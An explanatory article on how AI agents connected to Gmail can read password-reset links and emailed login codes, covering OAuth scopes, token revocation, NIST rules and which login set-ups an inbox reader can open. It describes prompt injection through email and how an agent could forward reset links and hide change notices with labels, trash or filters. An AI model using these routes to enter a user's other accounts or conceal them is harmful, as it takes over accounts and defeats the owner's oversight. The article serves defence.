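# How an AI agent with access to a Gmail account can obtain password-reset links and login codes, and how to prevent it

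## Passwords, second factors and the role of the mailbox

An AI agent with permission to read a Gmail account can open any message that arrives there, including those that other companies send to verify a customer's identity. Suppose a user connects an assistant to Gmail to file newsletters, flag messages that need an answer and draft replies. If a shop then emails the user a link for choosing a new password, and a bank emails a six-digit login code, the assistant can read both, even though the user didn't connect it for that purpose.

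AI access to Gmail, emailed reset links and emailed login codes are all ordinary features. Anthropic offers the Gmail connection to every user of its assistant Claude, according to its *Use Google Workspace connectors*. The shop platform Shopify emails a reset link to anyone who clicks "Forgot your password" and enters the account's address (*Can't log in*). J.P. Morgan Private Bank sends customers a one-time code by phone, email or text message after they enter their username and password (*How to enable Extra Security At Sign-In (2-Step Verification)*). In *Agentic Email*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) reports hearing of users who already let a language model read all their mail and answer some of it unattended, and he worries that many password resets go through the same account.

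### What a login proves

Authentication is how a service checks that the person logging in owns the account. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, describes a password as "something you know". A password is easy to copy. A thief who finds it in a leaked database can use it as well as the owner can, and the owner still has the password, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft.

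A second factor is a different kind of evidence from a password, most often possession of a device ("something you have"). A thief with a leaked password database does not have the owner's phone. Several methods are called second factors, but they prove different things.

An emailed code is a short single-use number that a service sends to the user's address on file and asks them to type in. Entering it proves that whoever is logging in can read the mailbox, or is in touch with someone who can. Cathay Bank's *Registering browser or device* describes the second factor to customers as something that only they have, then offers email as one way to deliver the code. A mailbox fits that description poorly because it is not a physical object that the customer keeps. NIST forbids email for this purpose on three grounds: a password alone may open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message on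 its way, and an attacker may reroute it by tampering with the internet's address system. The first ground matters most here, because if only a password protects the mailbox, the "second factor" amounts to a second password. NIST's list does not include a reader whom the owner has let in, such as an AI agent.

The standard does not bind private banks, and their practice varies. The Canadian bank CIBC no longer sends verification codes by email, citing account security. Its customers get codes by text message, voice call or a notification in the bank's app, and they need one to reset a password or make a large payment.

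A code sent by text message proves control of a phone number, so an agent that reads only email does not see it. NIST permits this method but restricts it. Because whoever takes over the number receives the code, NIST advises services to check for warning signs before sending one, such as a recent SIM change or a move to another carrier.

An authenticator app computes login codes itself, so the service doesn't send any. During setup, the app and the service agree on a secret key. At each login, the app combines the key with the current time to compute a short code, and the service repeats the calculation and compares the results. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web edition of the same standard, requires the time value to change at least every two minutes. A correct code proves possession of the key, which normally means possession of the phone. However, the user can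 still type the code into a fake site, whose operator can pass it on to the real one before it expires. The standard therefore classes app codes, like codes sent by text message, as vulnerable to phishing.

A passkey avoids that problem. It is a cryptographic key, held on a device or synced between devices, that works only on the genuine site. The service keeps a matching public key, which can only verify signatures. At login, the service sends a fresh random value, the device signs it with the passkey, and the service checks the signature. The user has no code to read out, forward or type into the wrong page, and nothing passes through the inbox.

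### Reset links, emailed codes and sign-in links

In the opening case, the bank's code is used in addition to a password, while the shop's link lets anyone who has it set a new password.

A reset link is a single-use web address, sent by email, that lets its holder set a new password. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes how to build one. The service generates a long random string, ties it to one user in its database, and emails that user a web address containing it. When someone opens the address, the service looks up the string and shows a form for a new password if the string is valid and unused. The service accepts the string as proof of identity. It can add a further check, such as security questions, but OWASP lists that as a step to take "if required".

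A sign-in link (often called a "magic link") replaces the password in the ordinary login. The user enters an email address, the service sends a link, and opening the link logs the user in. Slack and Medium offer this, according to Projects by IF's *Signing in to a service*, in a catalogue of design patterns. An emailed link can also be an extra check after the password. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) tested a version in which the user entered the correct password, then had to open an emailed link and confirm the new device.

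Emailed codes can serve more than one of these uses. The craft marketplace Etsy emails some users a security code as a "one-time password" when they try to sign in, and another when they change the address on the account. A thief can use a code only with a login page open where it can be entered, whereas a reset link usually works in any browser.

Services limit the damage by making reset links and login codes expire quickly. Etsy replaces a code if nobody enters it within five minutes. CIBC's codes expire after ten minutes or three wrong entries in a row. NIST also allows at most ten minutes for login codes sent over a separate channel. Short expiry times protect well against a person who searches through old mail, but much less against software that can read a message seconds after it arrives or anyone who can request a new link when the last one expires.

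### Why services chose email for recovery

Account recovery lets a user who has lost a password or second factor regain access to an account. Every service that uses passwords needs a recovery process because people forget passwords, and the service must then identify the user without the credential it normally checks.

*A Spark is Enough in a Straw World* (2018), a study of how websites manage passwords, names email as the most common method of password recovery. The other methods it describes are security questions, a previously used password, a code by phone, and trustees, who are friends the user has appointed in advance to vouch for them. *Web password recovery* (2018) cites a survey in which 92% of 138 websites recovered passwords by email. These figures are old and predate passkeys, but the reasons for using email still apply.

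The other recovery methods have drawbacks. Recovery through trustees requires friends and advance setup, and asking for an old password doesn't help users who forget their passwords. Strangers can often guess or look up the answers to security questions, so OWASP advises against relying on them alone. Nearly every customer already has an email address, which the service usually collected at registration. Nylas' *Why AI agents need email*, a page from a company that sells email software to developers, puts the number of email users at 4.4 billion, citing the data firm Statista. Sending a message costs almost nothing, and OWASP calls the emailed link the simplest and fastest method to implement. A service that recovers accounts by email also needs fewer staff to answer calls from locked-out users.

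*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) states that email recovery is safe only if the mailbox is at least as well secured as every account that depends on it. The shop cannot check this, because it does not know whether the customer's email password is strong and cannot find out what software the customer has since connected to the mailbox.

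Even NIST's standard, which bans emailing login codes, expressly exempts recovery codes. A service could therefore follow the standard by not emailing second factors, and still email a code that lets someone back into the account. A later section explains why this can make the password irrelevant.

### What an AI agent is, and what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a web browser. The model only produces text, by repeatedly computing a likely next token (a word or part of one) and adding it to the text so far. Ordinary software around the model does everything else.

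That software first assembles a text containing the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the necessary details in a fixed format. The software recognises the format, carries out the operation and appends the result to the text. The model then continues, and may call another tool. For Gmail, a connector carries out the operations. It links the agent to the mailbox and usually holds or uses the token that Google issued when the user gave permission.

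Anthropic's *Gmail* listing includes tools that search message threads, fetch a single message, reply, forward, send, label and create filters. An agent asked what needs an answer today might search for recent threads and then fetch the messages one by one. If the shop's reset email is among them, its full text, including the link, enters the model's working text even though nobody asked for it. Sending is more tightly guarded than reading, because Claude by default asks the user before it sends, replies or forwards. In what Anthropic calls Auto mode, Claude can take those actions without asking unless an automated check flags them, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky ones.

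A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and processes all of it in the same way. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is no distinction inside the model between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Training makes models tend to favour the user's wishes over commands in a document, but nothing in their design enforces this.

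Prompt injection exploits this with text in an email or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system and only writes something that the system will later read.

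Engineers have dealt before with systems that mix commands and data. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could issue commands to the network. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that a new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Similarly, text typed into a web form could run as a database command, and programmers fixed this by passing the command and the user's text separately. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, since they have no second channel for instructions.

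Malicious instructions are a greater concern in a mailbox than in most things an agent reads, because anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that such an instruction could lead Gemini Agent to send a user's Gmail messages to an outside service. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that an attacker could use hidden text in an email to extract verification codes and enter the user's other accounts.

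### Three parties, each with part of the picture

Three parties besides the user affect what happens to the shop's reset link, and none of them can observe the whole event. They are the mailbox provider (here Google), the agent together with its maker, and the service that sends the link or code.

Suppose someone enters the user's address in the shop's "forgot password" form. The shop records the request, emails a reset link, and a minute later records that a browser has opened the link and set a new password. The shop sees this as a successful recovery. It cannot tell whether the message was read by the user, an agent, or a stranger to whom the agent forwarded it. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity company Descope, told Tom's Guide in *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that agents use the same login pages as people, often without the website detecting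 them.

Google delivered the message and handled the connector's request to read it. A mailbox provider holds a good deal of information about its users' other accounts. Projects by IF lists the provider's record of every such login as a drawback of sign-in links. But Google does not have the conversation between the user and the assistant, so a request to fetch the shop's email looks much the same whether the agent is sorting mail or collecting reset links. Google also does not learn what happens at the shop afterwards, at least until the shop sends another email.

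The agent's maker has the conversation, so it can connect what the user asked for with what the agent read and did. Anthropic, for instance, stores the data that Claude retrieves from Gmail along with the chat in which it was used. But the maker cannot tell from a reset email who requested it, and it cannot see the shop's records. If the agent forwards the link and a person elsewhere opens it, the maker can see that the agent forwarded the link but not what happened afterwards.

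The user could in principle put all this together, but may not be looking. OWASP tells services to email the account's owner after every password reset. This is sound advice when the owner reads the email. In the opening case, the notice arrives in the mailbox the agent is sorting. According to Engadget, Claude can archive messages or move them to the trash, so the notice could leave the inbox before the owner sees it.

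Each party can also address only part of the problem. The email provider controls what it releases to an agent, the agent's maker controls what the agent may do with that data, and the service the user logs in to decides whether to trust email at all. In late November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports objections from business customers and developers, who said the controls could make it harder to build agents that use such data.

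## What a Gmail token lets an agent do

The token that Google issues to an AI agent's connector has one or more scopes, which determine whether the agent can read a reset link, see only that a message has arrived, or see nothing. The user's Google password is used only at the start, when the user signs in to authorize the connector.

### How the user grants access

OAuth is the standard by which a user lets an application act on an account without giving it the password. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes the procedure for software on the user's own computer. Applications on a company's servers follow much the same order, as Google explains in its overview:

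1. The agent's maker registers the application with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the application in later requests.
2. The user chooses to connect Gmail. The application opens a Google page in the browser and passes on its client ID and the scopes it wants.
3. Google checks whether the browser already has a logged-in session. If it doesn't, the user signs in with a password and any second factor the account requires.
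4. Google shows a consent screen with the application's name and a summary of the scopes. The user can accept, refuse, or often accept only some of the scopes.
5. If the user accepts, Google sends the application an authorization code, which works only once.
6. The application sends this code back to Google and receives an access token and a refresh token in exchange.

The authorization code travels through the user's device, where other software might intercept it. Google therefore tells makers of desktop software to add a check called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which prevents someone who has only the code from obtaining the tokens. In step 2, the application generates a random string of at least 43 characters and sends Google only a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly work out the string. In step 6, the application sends the string itself, and Google hashes it and checks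 that the result matches the hash from step 2.

From then on, the application attaches the access token to every request, such as a mailbox search or a request to fetch a message. In Google's sample response, this token lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour. When it expires, the application sends Google the refresh token and its client ID, and Google returns a new access token. This exchange involves no password or second factor, and the user doesn't have to be present.

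An assistant that sorts mail overnight depends on this arrangement, but it also means that a strong Google login does not restrict an agent that is already connected. If a user signs in to Google with a passkey in step 3, the agent can still fetch a login code from the user's bank three weeks later without any new check. If the browser is already logged in, Google may not even ask for the password when the user grants access.

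Google's access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. An application can tie its refresh token to a cryptographic key on one device, so that a copy of the token is useless elsewhere. This protection is optional and doesn't extend to access tokens. A later section covers token theft.

### Which scopes expose a reset link or a code

Google classifies Gmail scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. The table shows the class of each relevant scope and whether that scope alone lets an agent see a reset link or emailed code in mail the user has received.

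| Scope | What it allows | Google's class | Reset link | Emailed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | Restricted | No | Only if it is in the subject line |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send messages, and move them to the trash | Restricted | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send messages | Restricted | No | No |
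| gmail.send | Send messages | Sensitive | No | No |
| gmail.settings.basic | View and change settings and filters | Restricted | No | No |
| Full mail access | Read, write, send and permanently delete messages | Restricted | Yes | Yes |

Three of the seven scopes expose message bodies, and each covers all of the user's mail. The scopes differ in the actions they allow, but none restricts an application to certain senders or subjects. A user therefore can't grant an agent access to newsletters without also granting it access to password-reset links. Google has narrower scopes for add-ons, but these allow access to messages only while the user is running the add-on in Gmail, so an agent that works unattended can't rely on them.

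Google lets an application that has only the gmail.metadata scope read an email's headers, the lines at the top that give the sender, recipient, date and subject, but not its body. An agent with this scope therefore can't get a reset link from the body, but it can read a login code if the service puts it in the subject line, as in "Your code is 493021". Chilkat's *Read selected headers for a page of Gmail messages*, a programming example from a software vendor, retrieves the sender, subject and date of recent messages with this scope alone. The agent can't use Gmail's search to find the message, according to Google's *Method* page on listing messages, but it can list the newest mail and read the subjects one by one. The sender lines also show which shops and banks the user has accounts with, which helps anyone deciding where to request a reset.

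An agent with only the gmail.send scope can send mail in the user's name but can't read any, including replies and reset links. The gmail.compose scope adds access to drafts but still doesn't expose reset links. Google nevertheless classes it as "restricted", along with gmail.readonly, which exposes every reset link in the mailbox. Google's classes are therefore a poor guide to this particular risk.

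Full mail access is the broadest scope. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, it covers IMAP, POP and SMTP, the older protocols mail programs use to fetch and send messages. Google tells developers to request it only if their application must delete messages immediately and permanently, because narrower scopes cover everything else. But the developer of a Gmail connector on Glama, a directory of such software, warns that an application with full mail access still needs gmail.settings.basic to create filters.

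### What write access adds

An agent with read access to a Gmail account can obtain password-reset links and login codes. If it also has write access, it can send them to others and hide what happened.

An agent with gmail.readonly can fetch the shop's reset email, but it needs another tool, such as a web browser, to open the link or send it to anyone. With gmail.modify, it can forward the email from the user's address.

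The shop then emails a notice that the password has changed. In Gmail, the inbox is a label, and so is a message's unread status. Google's *MCP Reference* describes the Gmail server that Google runs for AI agents, whose tools can add and remove labels, including INBOX, UNREAD, SPAM and TRASH. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent can remove INBOX and UNREAD to take the notice out of the inbox and mark it as read. It can also label a whole thread, and the label then applies to later messages in that thread, so a second warning from the shop could disappear too. The user might still notice an alert on their phone, but only if they look before the agent acts or the phone keeps the alert afterwards.

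Under gmail.modify, an agent can move the notice to the trash but can't permanently delete it right away, so a user who suspects something can still look for it there. An agent with full mail access can delete the notice immediately and permanently, leaving no copy in the mailbox.

A filter is a rule that Gmail applies to each message as it arrives, such as archiving everything from a certain sender. An agent with gmail.settings.basic could create a filter that keeps the shop's notices out of the inbox without any further action by the agent. Gmail stores the filter in the mailbox's settings, so it keeps working after the user disconnects the agent. Anyone who removes a suspicious application should therefore check the filters too.

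The token determines the most an agent can do in Gmail, but the agent's software may restrict it further. For example, Claude asks the user by default before it sends a message. Anthropic enforces that restriction in its own product. Google checks only whether the token has a suitable scope, so it would accept the same request without the user's approval.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini request

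OpenAI's ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of its help page on connected Google apps, listed the same scope in October. With this scope, ChatGPT can read every reset link and code in a connected mailbox, and its token would also allow it to send mail and move messages to the trash. Since 28 August 2026, subscribers on some plans have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, which can give a single conversation access to both a private and a work mailbox.

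OpenAI also lets some users set up tasks that run when an email arrives, with conditions on the sender or subject. Such a task could read a login code before it expires. A company administrator can switch off individual Gmail actions, and ChatGPT then requests only the scopes the remaining actions need. However, gmail.modify is the only Gmail scope on OpenAI's list, so switching off sending probably doesn't reduce the token's access.

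Anthropic lists the tools in Claude's Gmail connector but not its scopes. The tools can move messages to the trash and create filters, and no single scope in the table covers both. The most likely combination is gmail.modify with gmail.settings.basic, which Google requires for creating filters through its own Gmail server. Powerdrill's *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, says Anthropic marks the connector as "Made by Google", which would fit with Claude using that server.

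Anthropic's Gmail connector can probably send email as well as read it. 9to5Google reported on 18 August that Claude had gained the ability to send email, and Anthropic's help pages tell users that Google's consent screen will mention sending. Another Anthropic page, still online in December 2026, describes the connector as read-only and unable to send or modify messages, but it is probably out of date. The connector exposes reset links either way, because an agent needs only read access to obtain them.

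Users can also connect Google's Gmail server to Claude themselves. In August 2026, Google's setup instructions specified the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes, and the server's tools could write drafts but not send them.

Gemini works differently because Google makes both the assistant and the mailbox. Gemini can find and summarise information from Gmail once the user signs in with the same Google account, turns on certain settings and connects the Google Workspace app. Google lists no OAuth scopes for this connection, so users have to rely on its description of Gemini's features to know what Gemini can do with their mail. With ChatGPT, the OAuth scope sets a limit that Google enforces on another company's product.

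### How Google vets applications

How closely Google examines an application also depends on its scopes. Non-sensitive scopes require only basic verification, and sensitive scopes require additional verification. Restricted scopes have their own verification process, and an application that stores the data on servers or sends it through them must also pass a security assessment. This includes any assistant that processes mail in its maker's data centre. Nylas calls the assessment CASA and notes that both gmail.compose and gmail.readonly trigger it.

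Some agents get access to a mailbox without this scrutiny. A developer can keep an application in "testing" status and add people by name as test users. Google also offers a quick setup for people who want to connect an agent to their own mailbox, and it doesn't require verification for an application that serves only its owner's account. Company and school administrators can be stricter and allow only applications they trust. Google advises developers to get verified partly because administrators may be warier of unverified applications.

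Verification can screen out impostors and careless developers, but it happens before an agent reads a user's mail and cannot show how a model will react to a particular message. Google advises people who connect an agent to its Gmail server not to let it process email from unverified sources, because of the risk of prompt injection, but sorting such email is often the agent's job.

Google also now requires developers whose applications call the Gmail server on a user's behalf to declare in Google's settings that the application is an AI-powered agent. This lets Google treat agents differently from ordinary mail programs, at least when they use that server.

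### How long access lasts, and what ends it

A refresh token usually has no fixed expiry date, and signing out of Gmail does not invalidate it. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the browser session only starts the OAuth procedure, after which the session and the refresh token have separate lifetimes.

The surest way for a user to end an application's access is to revoke it, which Google says they can do by opening the list of linked apps in their Google Account, selecting the application and choosing "Remove access". The application can also revoke its own token, for instance when a customer cancels a subscription. Revocation stops the application from reading messages in future, but the developer may still hold copies, and Google tells users that they may have to ask for these to be deleted. Revocation also does not undo a password reset that has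 already taken place at another service, such as a shop.

Changing the Google password usually works as well. If a token has at least one mail scope, a password change revokes the whole token, including any access to other Google data. Google introduced this rule for business customers on 5 October 2016, as announced in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (Winser and Chun, 2016). Google had earlier planned to cover more kinds of scope but chose a less disruptive version.

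Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that the rule covers access tokens as well as refresh tokens, but it has exceptions:

- Programs written in Apps Script, Google's own scripting platform, keep their access even if they read mail.
- If the user changes the password on an Android device, that device can go on syncing the account.
- A mail program with an open IMAP connection can keep using it until its access token expires, usually within an hour.
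- The rule does not affect app passwords, which are separate passwords for programs that don't use OAuth.

The first exception matters most for AI agents, because someone can build an agent in Apps Script. A user who suspects misuse should therefore remove the application's access as well as change the password. Adding a second factor to the Google account may not disable the token either. Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?* reproduces Google's list of reasons a token stops working, and adding a second factor is not on it.

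A refresh token also expires on its own after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). Forgotten applications that sit idle therefore lose access, but an agent that checks the mailbox every morning never reaches the limit. Neither does an abandoned connector if its software keeps polling for new mail.

Google says that users may be able to limit how long an application can access their data, and its help page mentions periods of 30 or 180 days for sharing copies of data. But Google tells developers that only some products offer time-based access, and its example is a service for transferring data out of Google, so a user who connects an agent to Gmail may not see the option.

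If an application in testing requests any Gmail scope, its refresh tokens expire after seven days. This mostly affects people who build their own agents, who must log in again every week or move the application out of testing.

Google also allows at most 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID. Issuing another invalidates the oldest one without warning. This would rarely cut off an assistant that a user has connected only once or twice.

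Google lets organisations that use its cloud computing platform require users to log in again after a set period of one to 24 hours. When that period ends, applications with access to the platform lose it. The policy covers only applications that request the cloud platform's scope, so it doesn't affect a connector that requests only Gmail access.

### Agents that use a logged-in browser

Some agents reach Gmail without a token. A browser agent clicks and types in a web browser, and if the user is logged in to Gmail in that browser, the agent sees the mailbox as the user does. Google recognises the user by a cookie, a string that the browser stores after login and sends with each request. This cookie has no scopes, so the user can't grant a browser agent read-only access, whereas an OAuth application can request only gmail.readonly. Any limits must come from the agent's own software or from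 the checks that Google applies to everyone who uses its pages.

An agent with only a Gmail token can read the shop's reset link but can't open it, while a browser agent can open the link in the next tab, fill in the form and choose a new password. An agent with both a Gmail connector and a browser can do the same, even if the browser is not logged in to Google.

The user has to revoke the two kinds of access separately. Signing out of Google in the browser stops the browser agent but leaves the connector's token working, while removing the connector from the list of linked apps leaves the browser session open. One product may use both kinds of access. When Claude edits a Google document, it makes the changes through a connector, but the pane that shows the document needs its own Google session. On the web, according to Anthropic, that is the session already open in the user's browser.

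### What a Gmail token does not permit

An access token works only for the operations and data in its scopes. A token with only Gmail scopes therefore doesn't let an agent change the Google account's password or access the user's calendar or contacts.

Google's help text used to state that even an application with "full account access" can't change the password, delete the account or send money through Google Pay, according to a copy on the blog dlsaworld (2018). iMore told its readers the same. Google's current help page on third-party access no longer contains that sentence, but it still says that applications can reach only the data and services the user has authorised. This implies that a Gmail token doesn't allow those actions either.

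An agent on a personal account can't use the Gmail API to give someone else ongoing access to the mailbox. The scope that controls who can manage a user's mail, gmail.settings.sharing, is available only to Google Workspace organisations, for administrative purposes.

These limits protect the Google account itself, but not the user's accounts at other companies.

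## Why reading the mailbox can replace knowing the password

Each company decides what to accept as proof of identity, and many accept the ability to read an email. A Gmail token can therefore help an agent get into the user's account at a shop or a bank, even though it doesn't open that account directly. The effect on an account depends on the steps the service follows during a reset and on which combinations of proofs are enough to get in.

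### What a service checks during a reset

In full, the reset outlined earlier runs like this if the service follows OWASP's advice:

1. Someone enters an email address or username in the "forgot password" form. The service gives the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not the account exists, so strangers can't use the form to find out who its customers are.
2. If the account exists, the service generates a long random string and links it to that user in its database.
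3. The service stores a hash of the string, so a thief who copies the database can't reconstruct the link.
4. The service puts the string itself into a web address and emails it to the address on file.
5. When someone opens the link, the service hashes the string it receives and looks for a match. It also checks that the string hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
6. The service shows a form for a new password, saves what the person enters and cancels the string.

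The old password keeps working until step 6, so a stranger who fills in the form can't lock the owner out. The service never asks for the old password, only for the string from step 4. Outside the service, that string exists only in the mailbox, so the reset tests only whether someone can read the message containing it.

Services are often stricter about changing a password while logged in than about resetting a forgotten one. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, created accounts on 111 popular websites and worked through the forms for changing and resetting a password. Of the 96 sites with a form for changing it, 80 asked for the current password. Sites can't ask for the current password during a reset, because resets are for people who have forgotten it. After a reset, 51 of 109 sites logged the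 user in automatically, although OWASP advises sending the user back to the ordinary login page. Four sites had no reset form and instead emailed a link that logged the user in.

A reset leaves one trace because the owner's old password stops working, but the owner may not type it for weeks if their phone and browser stay logged in. Only seven of the 109 sites announced that a reset would end all existing sessions.

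### What an emailed login code checks

An emailed code works much the same way. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) describes how the service stores the code, or a value derived from it, and compares that with what the user types.

OWASP's *Out of Band Verifier*, from an older edition of its security checklist, recommends storing only a hash of the code and describes six random digits as typically enough. Hashing protects a six-digit code less well than a long reset string. Someone who steals the database can hash all million possible codes to find the match, although the code will usually have expired by then.

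With an emailed login code, as with a reset link, the service checks whether someone can read the message. Mattukat and Lichter conclude that the method's security depends entirely on the user's email account. Any weakness in that account also weakens the service's login, and the service can't fix it.

### Working out which proofs are enough

Most services offer more than one way into an account, and an intruder needs only one of them. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, wrote the login and reset rules of 50 major websites as logical expressions, then simplified them with a technique from circuit design. The same approach works here with four letters:

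- P is knowledge of the password.
- E is access to the mailbox.
- T is a code from an authenticator app.
- K is a passkey.

In a login rule, "and" means that a person needs both proofs, and "or" means that either is enough. If a service resets passwords by email, a person who can read the mailbox (E) can get a working password (P), so "P" in the rule becomes "P or E".

| How the service is set up | What gets a person in | Simplified |
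|---|---|---|
| Password, with reset by email | P or E | P or E |
| Password and emailed code, with reset by email | (P or E) and E | E |
| Password and app code, with reset by email | (P or E) and T | (P and T) or (E and T) |
| Password and app code, with both recoverable by email | (P or E) and (T or E) | E or (P and T) |
| Passkey, with email as a fallback | K or E | K or E |

If an account's password can be reset by email, anyone who knows the password or can read the mailbox can get in. A longer password is harder to guess, but it doesn't stop someone who can read the mailbox, because they can set a new password without knowing the old one.

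If a service also emails a code at login, a person who can read the mailbox can reset the password, log in with the new one and read the code. The right password isn't enough without access to the mailbox, because the person can't get the code. The expression therefore simplifies to E, access to the mailbox, and knowing the password (P) makes no difference.

The emailed code still protects against someone who finds the password in a leaked database, since that person can enter an account protected by "P or E" but not one protected by "E". It adds no protection against an agent that reads the mailbox.

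If a service requires an app code as well as a password, someone who can read the mailbox can still reset the password, but they also need the app code, which never passes through email. Knowing the password is therefore optional. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent example for text messages. If a site asks for a password and a texted code but resets passwords by email, a person with access to the mailbox and the phone number can get in without knowing the password.

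This result holds only if the service requires the app code after a reset. If the reset page logs the user in without the code, access to the mailbox is again enough. Krause and colleagues found 51 automatic logins, but they left optional second factors switched off, so their count doesn't show how often a reset bypasses the code.

People lose phones, so a service needs some way to remove or replace a lost authenticator app. If it does this by email, "T" becomes "T or E", and the full requirement becomes "(P or E) and (T or E)". E alone satisfies both brackets, so this simplifies to "E or (P and T)". A mailbox reader therefore needs neither the password nor the app code, even though the owner still enters both at every login and the account seems as well protected as before.

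Users can also create this weakness themselves. Many services issue backup codes for when the app is unavailable. Wang and colleagues point out that these codes are in effect another password, which the user has to store somewhere. If the user emails the codes to themselves, an agent that can search the mailbox can find them.

An intruder can't get a passkey from an inbox, but if the login page also offers to email a login link, they can request that instead. Removing the email option leaves the passkey as the only way to log in. If a user adds a passkey but keeps an old password and its email reset, any of the three will open the account, so it is no more secure than it was without the passkey.

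Setting E to true and everything else to false in any of these expressions shows whether someone who can only read the mailbox could get in. Four of the five set-ups in the table still let that person in. The exception is the set-up with an app code that email can't replace. Users can do roughly the same test on their own accounts by checking what a service offers someone who has lost everything except their email. The table doesn't show how common each set-up is, which the next section covers.

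Reset links for a user's older email account may also go to the Gmail address. An agent that reads Gmail could then use one to get into the older mailbox, and from there into accounts still registered to the old address.

### Guessing a code and reading it

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values. If a service allows five guesses, an attacker who can't see the code has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures, which raises the chance to 1 in 10,000. It chose that limit as a compromise between stopping guesses and avoiding lockouts of legitimate users.

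NIST also forbids services from resetting the count of failed attempts when they issue a new code. Without that rule, an attacker could make five guesses, request another code and start again. The chance of success would be about 0.5% after 1,000 codes and 50% after roughly 139,000. Software could try that many codes if nothing slowed it down.

A mailbox reader can copy the code and enter it correctly on the first attempt, so the service has no failed attempts to count or notice. A longer code doesn't stop them either. Five guesses at an eight-digit code have only a 1 in 20 million chance of including the right one, but a mailbox reader can copy eight digits as easily as six. They can also copy the random string in a reset link, even if it is far too long to guess.

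### Why a ten-minute expiry does little against software

Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, says in its help page *Email Authentication (MFA)* that login emails expire after five minutes by default and can be set to last up to 30. The same setting applies to password-reset emails. Okta describes ten minutes or less as accepted practice.

A snooping relative who checks the mailbox once an hour has a one in six chance of seeing a ten-minute code before it expires, if the code arrives at a random time. Software that checks every minute finds every such code with at least nine minutes left, and an agent that runs whenever an email arrives may have it within seconds. Anyone who can both request the code and direct the agent can have the agent check as soon as the code arrives.

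A service can't solve this by making codes expire much sooner. Mattukat and Lichter note that spam filters, network congestion and connection problems can delay a code or stop it from arriving. With a 30-second limit, many customers would open the email too late, but a fast agent might still use the code in time.

Login codes expire so quickly that an assistant that sorts mail once a night will mostly find expired ones. Recovery messages can stay valid much longer. NIST allows a recovery code sent by email to last up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for a login code, which gives a nightly agent time to find it before it expires.

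### Why NIST bans emailed login codes but allows emailed recovery codes

The July 2025 edition of NIST's standard, SP 800-63B-4, states that email "SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication". In out-of-band authentication, the service sends a secret over a different channel from the one the user is logging in on. The capitals mark an absolute requirement for anyone who follows the standard.

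The ban follows from NIST's definition of an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user possesses and controls, and that the service can contact individually. A phone with a particular SIM card fits this definition, but a mailbox does not, because anyone with the right credentials can open it on any device. The weaknesses that NIST lists (access with only a password, interception and rerouting) are all ways to get the code without the user's device.

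NIST also allows both channels to end on the same device only if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. NIST wrote this condition about devices, but it is relevant to AI agents because an agent with access to a mailbox and a browser can copy a code from the email into the login page while the user is away. In an FAQ on the previous edition, NIST (2022) described entering a one-time code as a way to show that a person intended to log in, which can help against malware that acts without the user's knowledge. If an agent enters the code, it no longer shows that the person intended to log in.

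NIST's *Change Log* records that the 2025 edition lifted a ban on sending codes to internet phone numbers, but the ban on sending them by email remains.

The exception covers codes that confirm an email address and codes that let a user recover an account. NIST's stated reason is that these "are not authentication processes". It treats recovery as a rare event that may be slow and inconvenient, and that always triggers a notice to the user. NIST allows a single emailed code to recover an account that needs only one factor. For an account that needs two, the user must provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and use an authenticator that still works, or repeat the identity check they completed at enrollment.

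For an account that needs two factors, the ban and the exception are fairly consistent, because the mailbox alone isn't enough to recover the account unless the user has also saved a recovery code there. But a password counts as an authenticator, so a password and an emailed recovery code are together enough for recovery, even though NIST rejects the same pair as a two-factor login. Under the standard's rules, an intruder who has both can therefore be refused a login and still recover the account.

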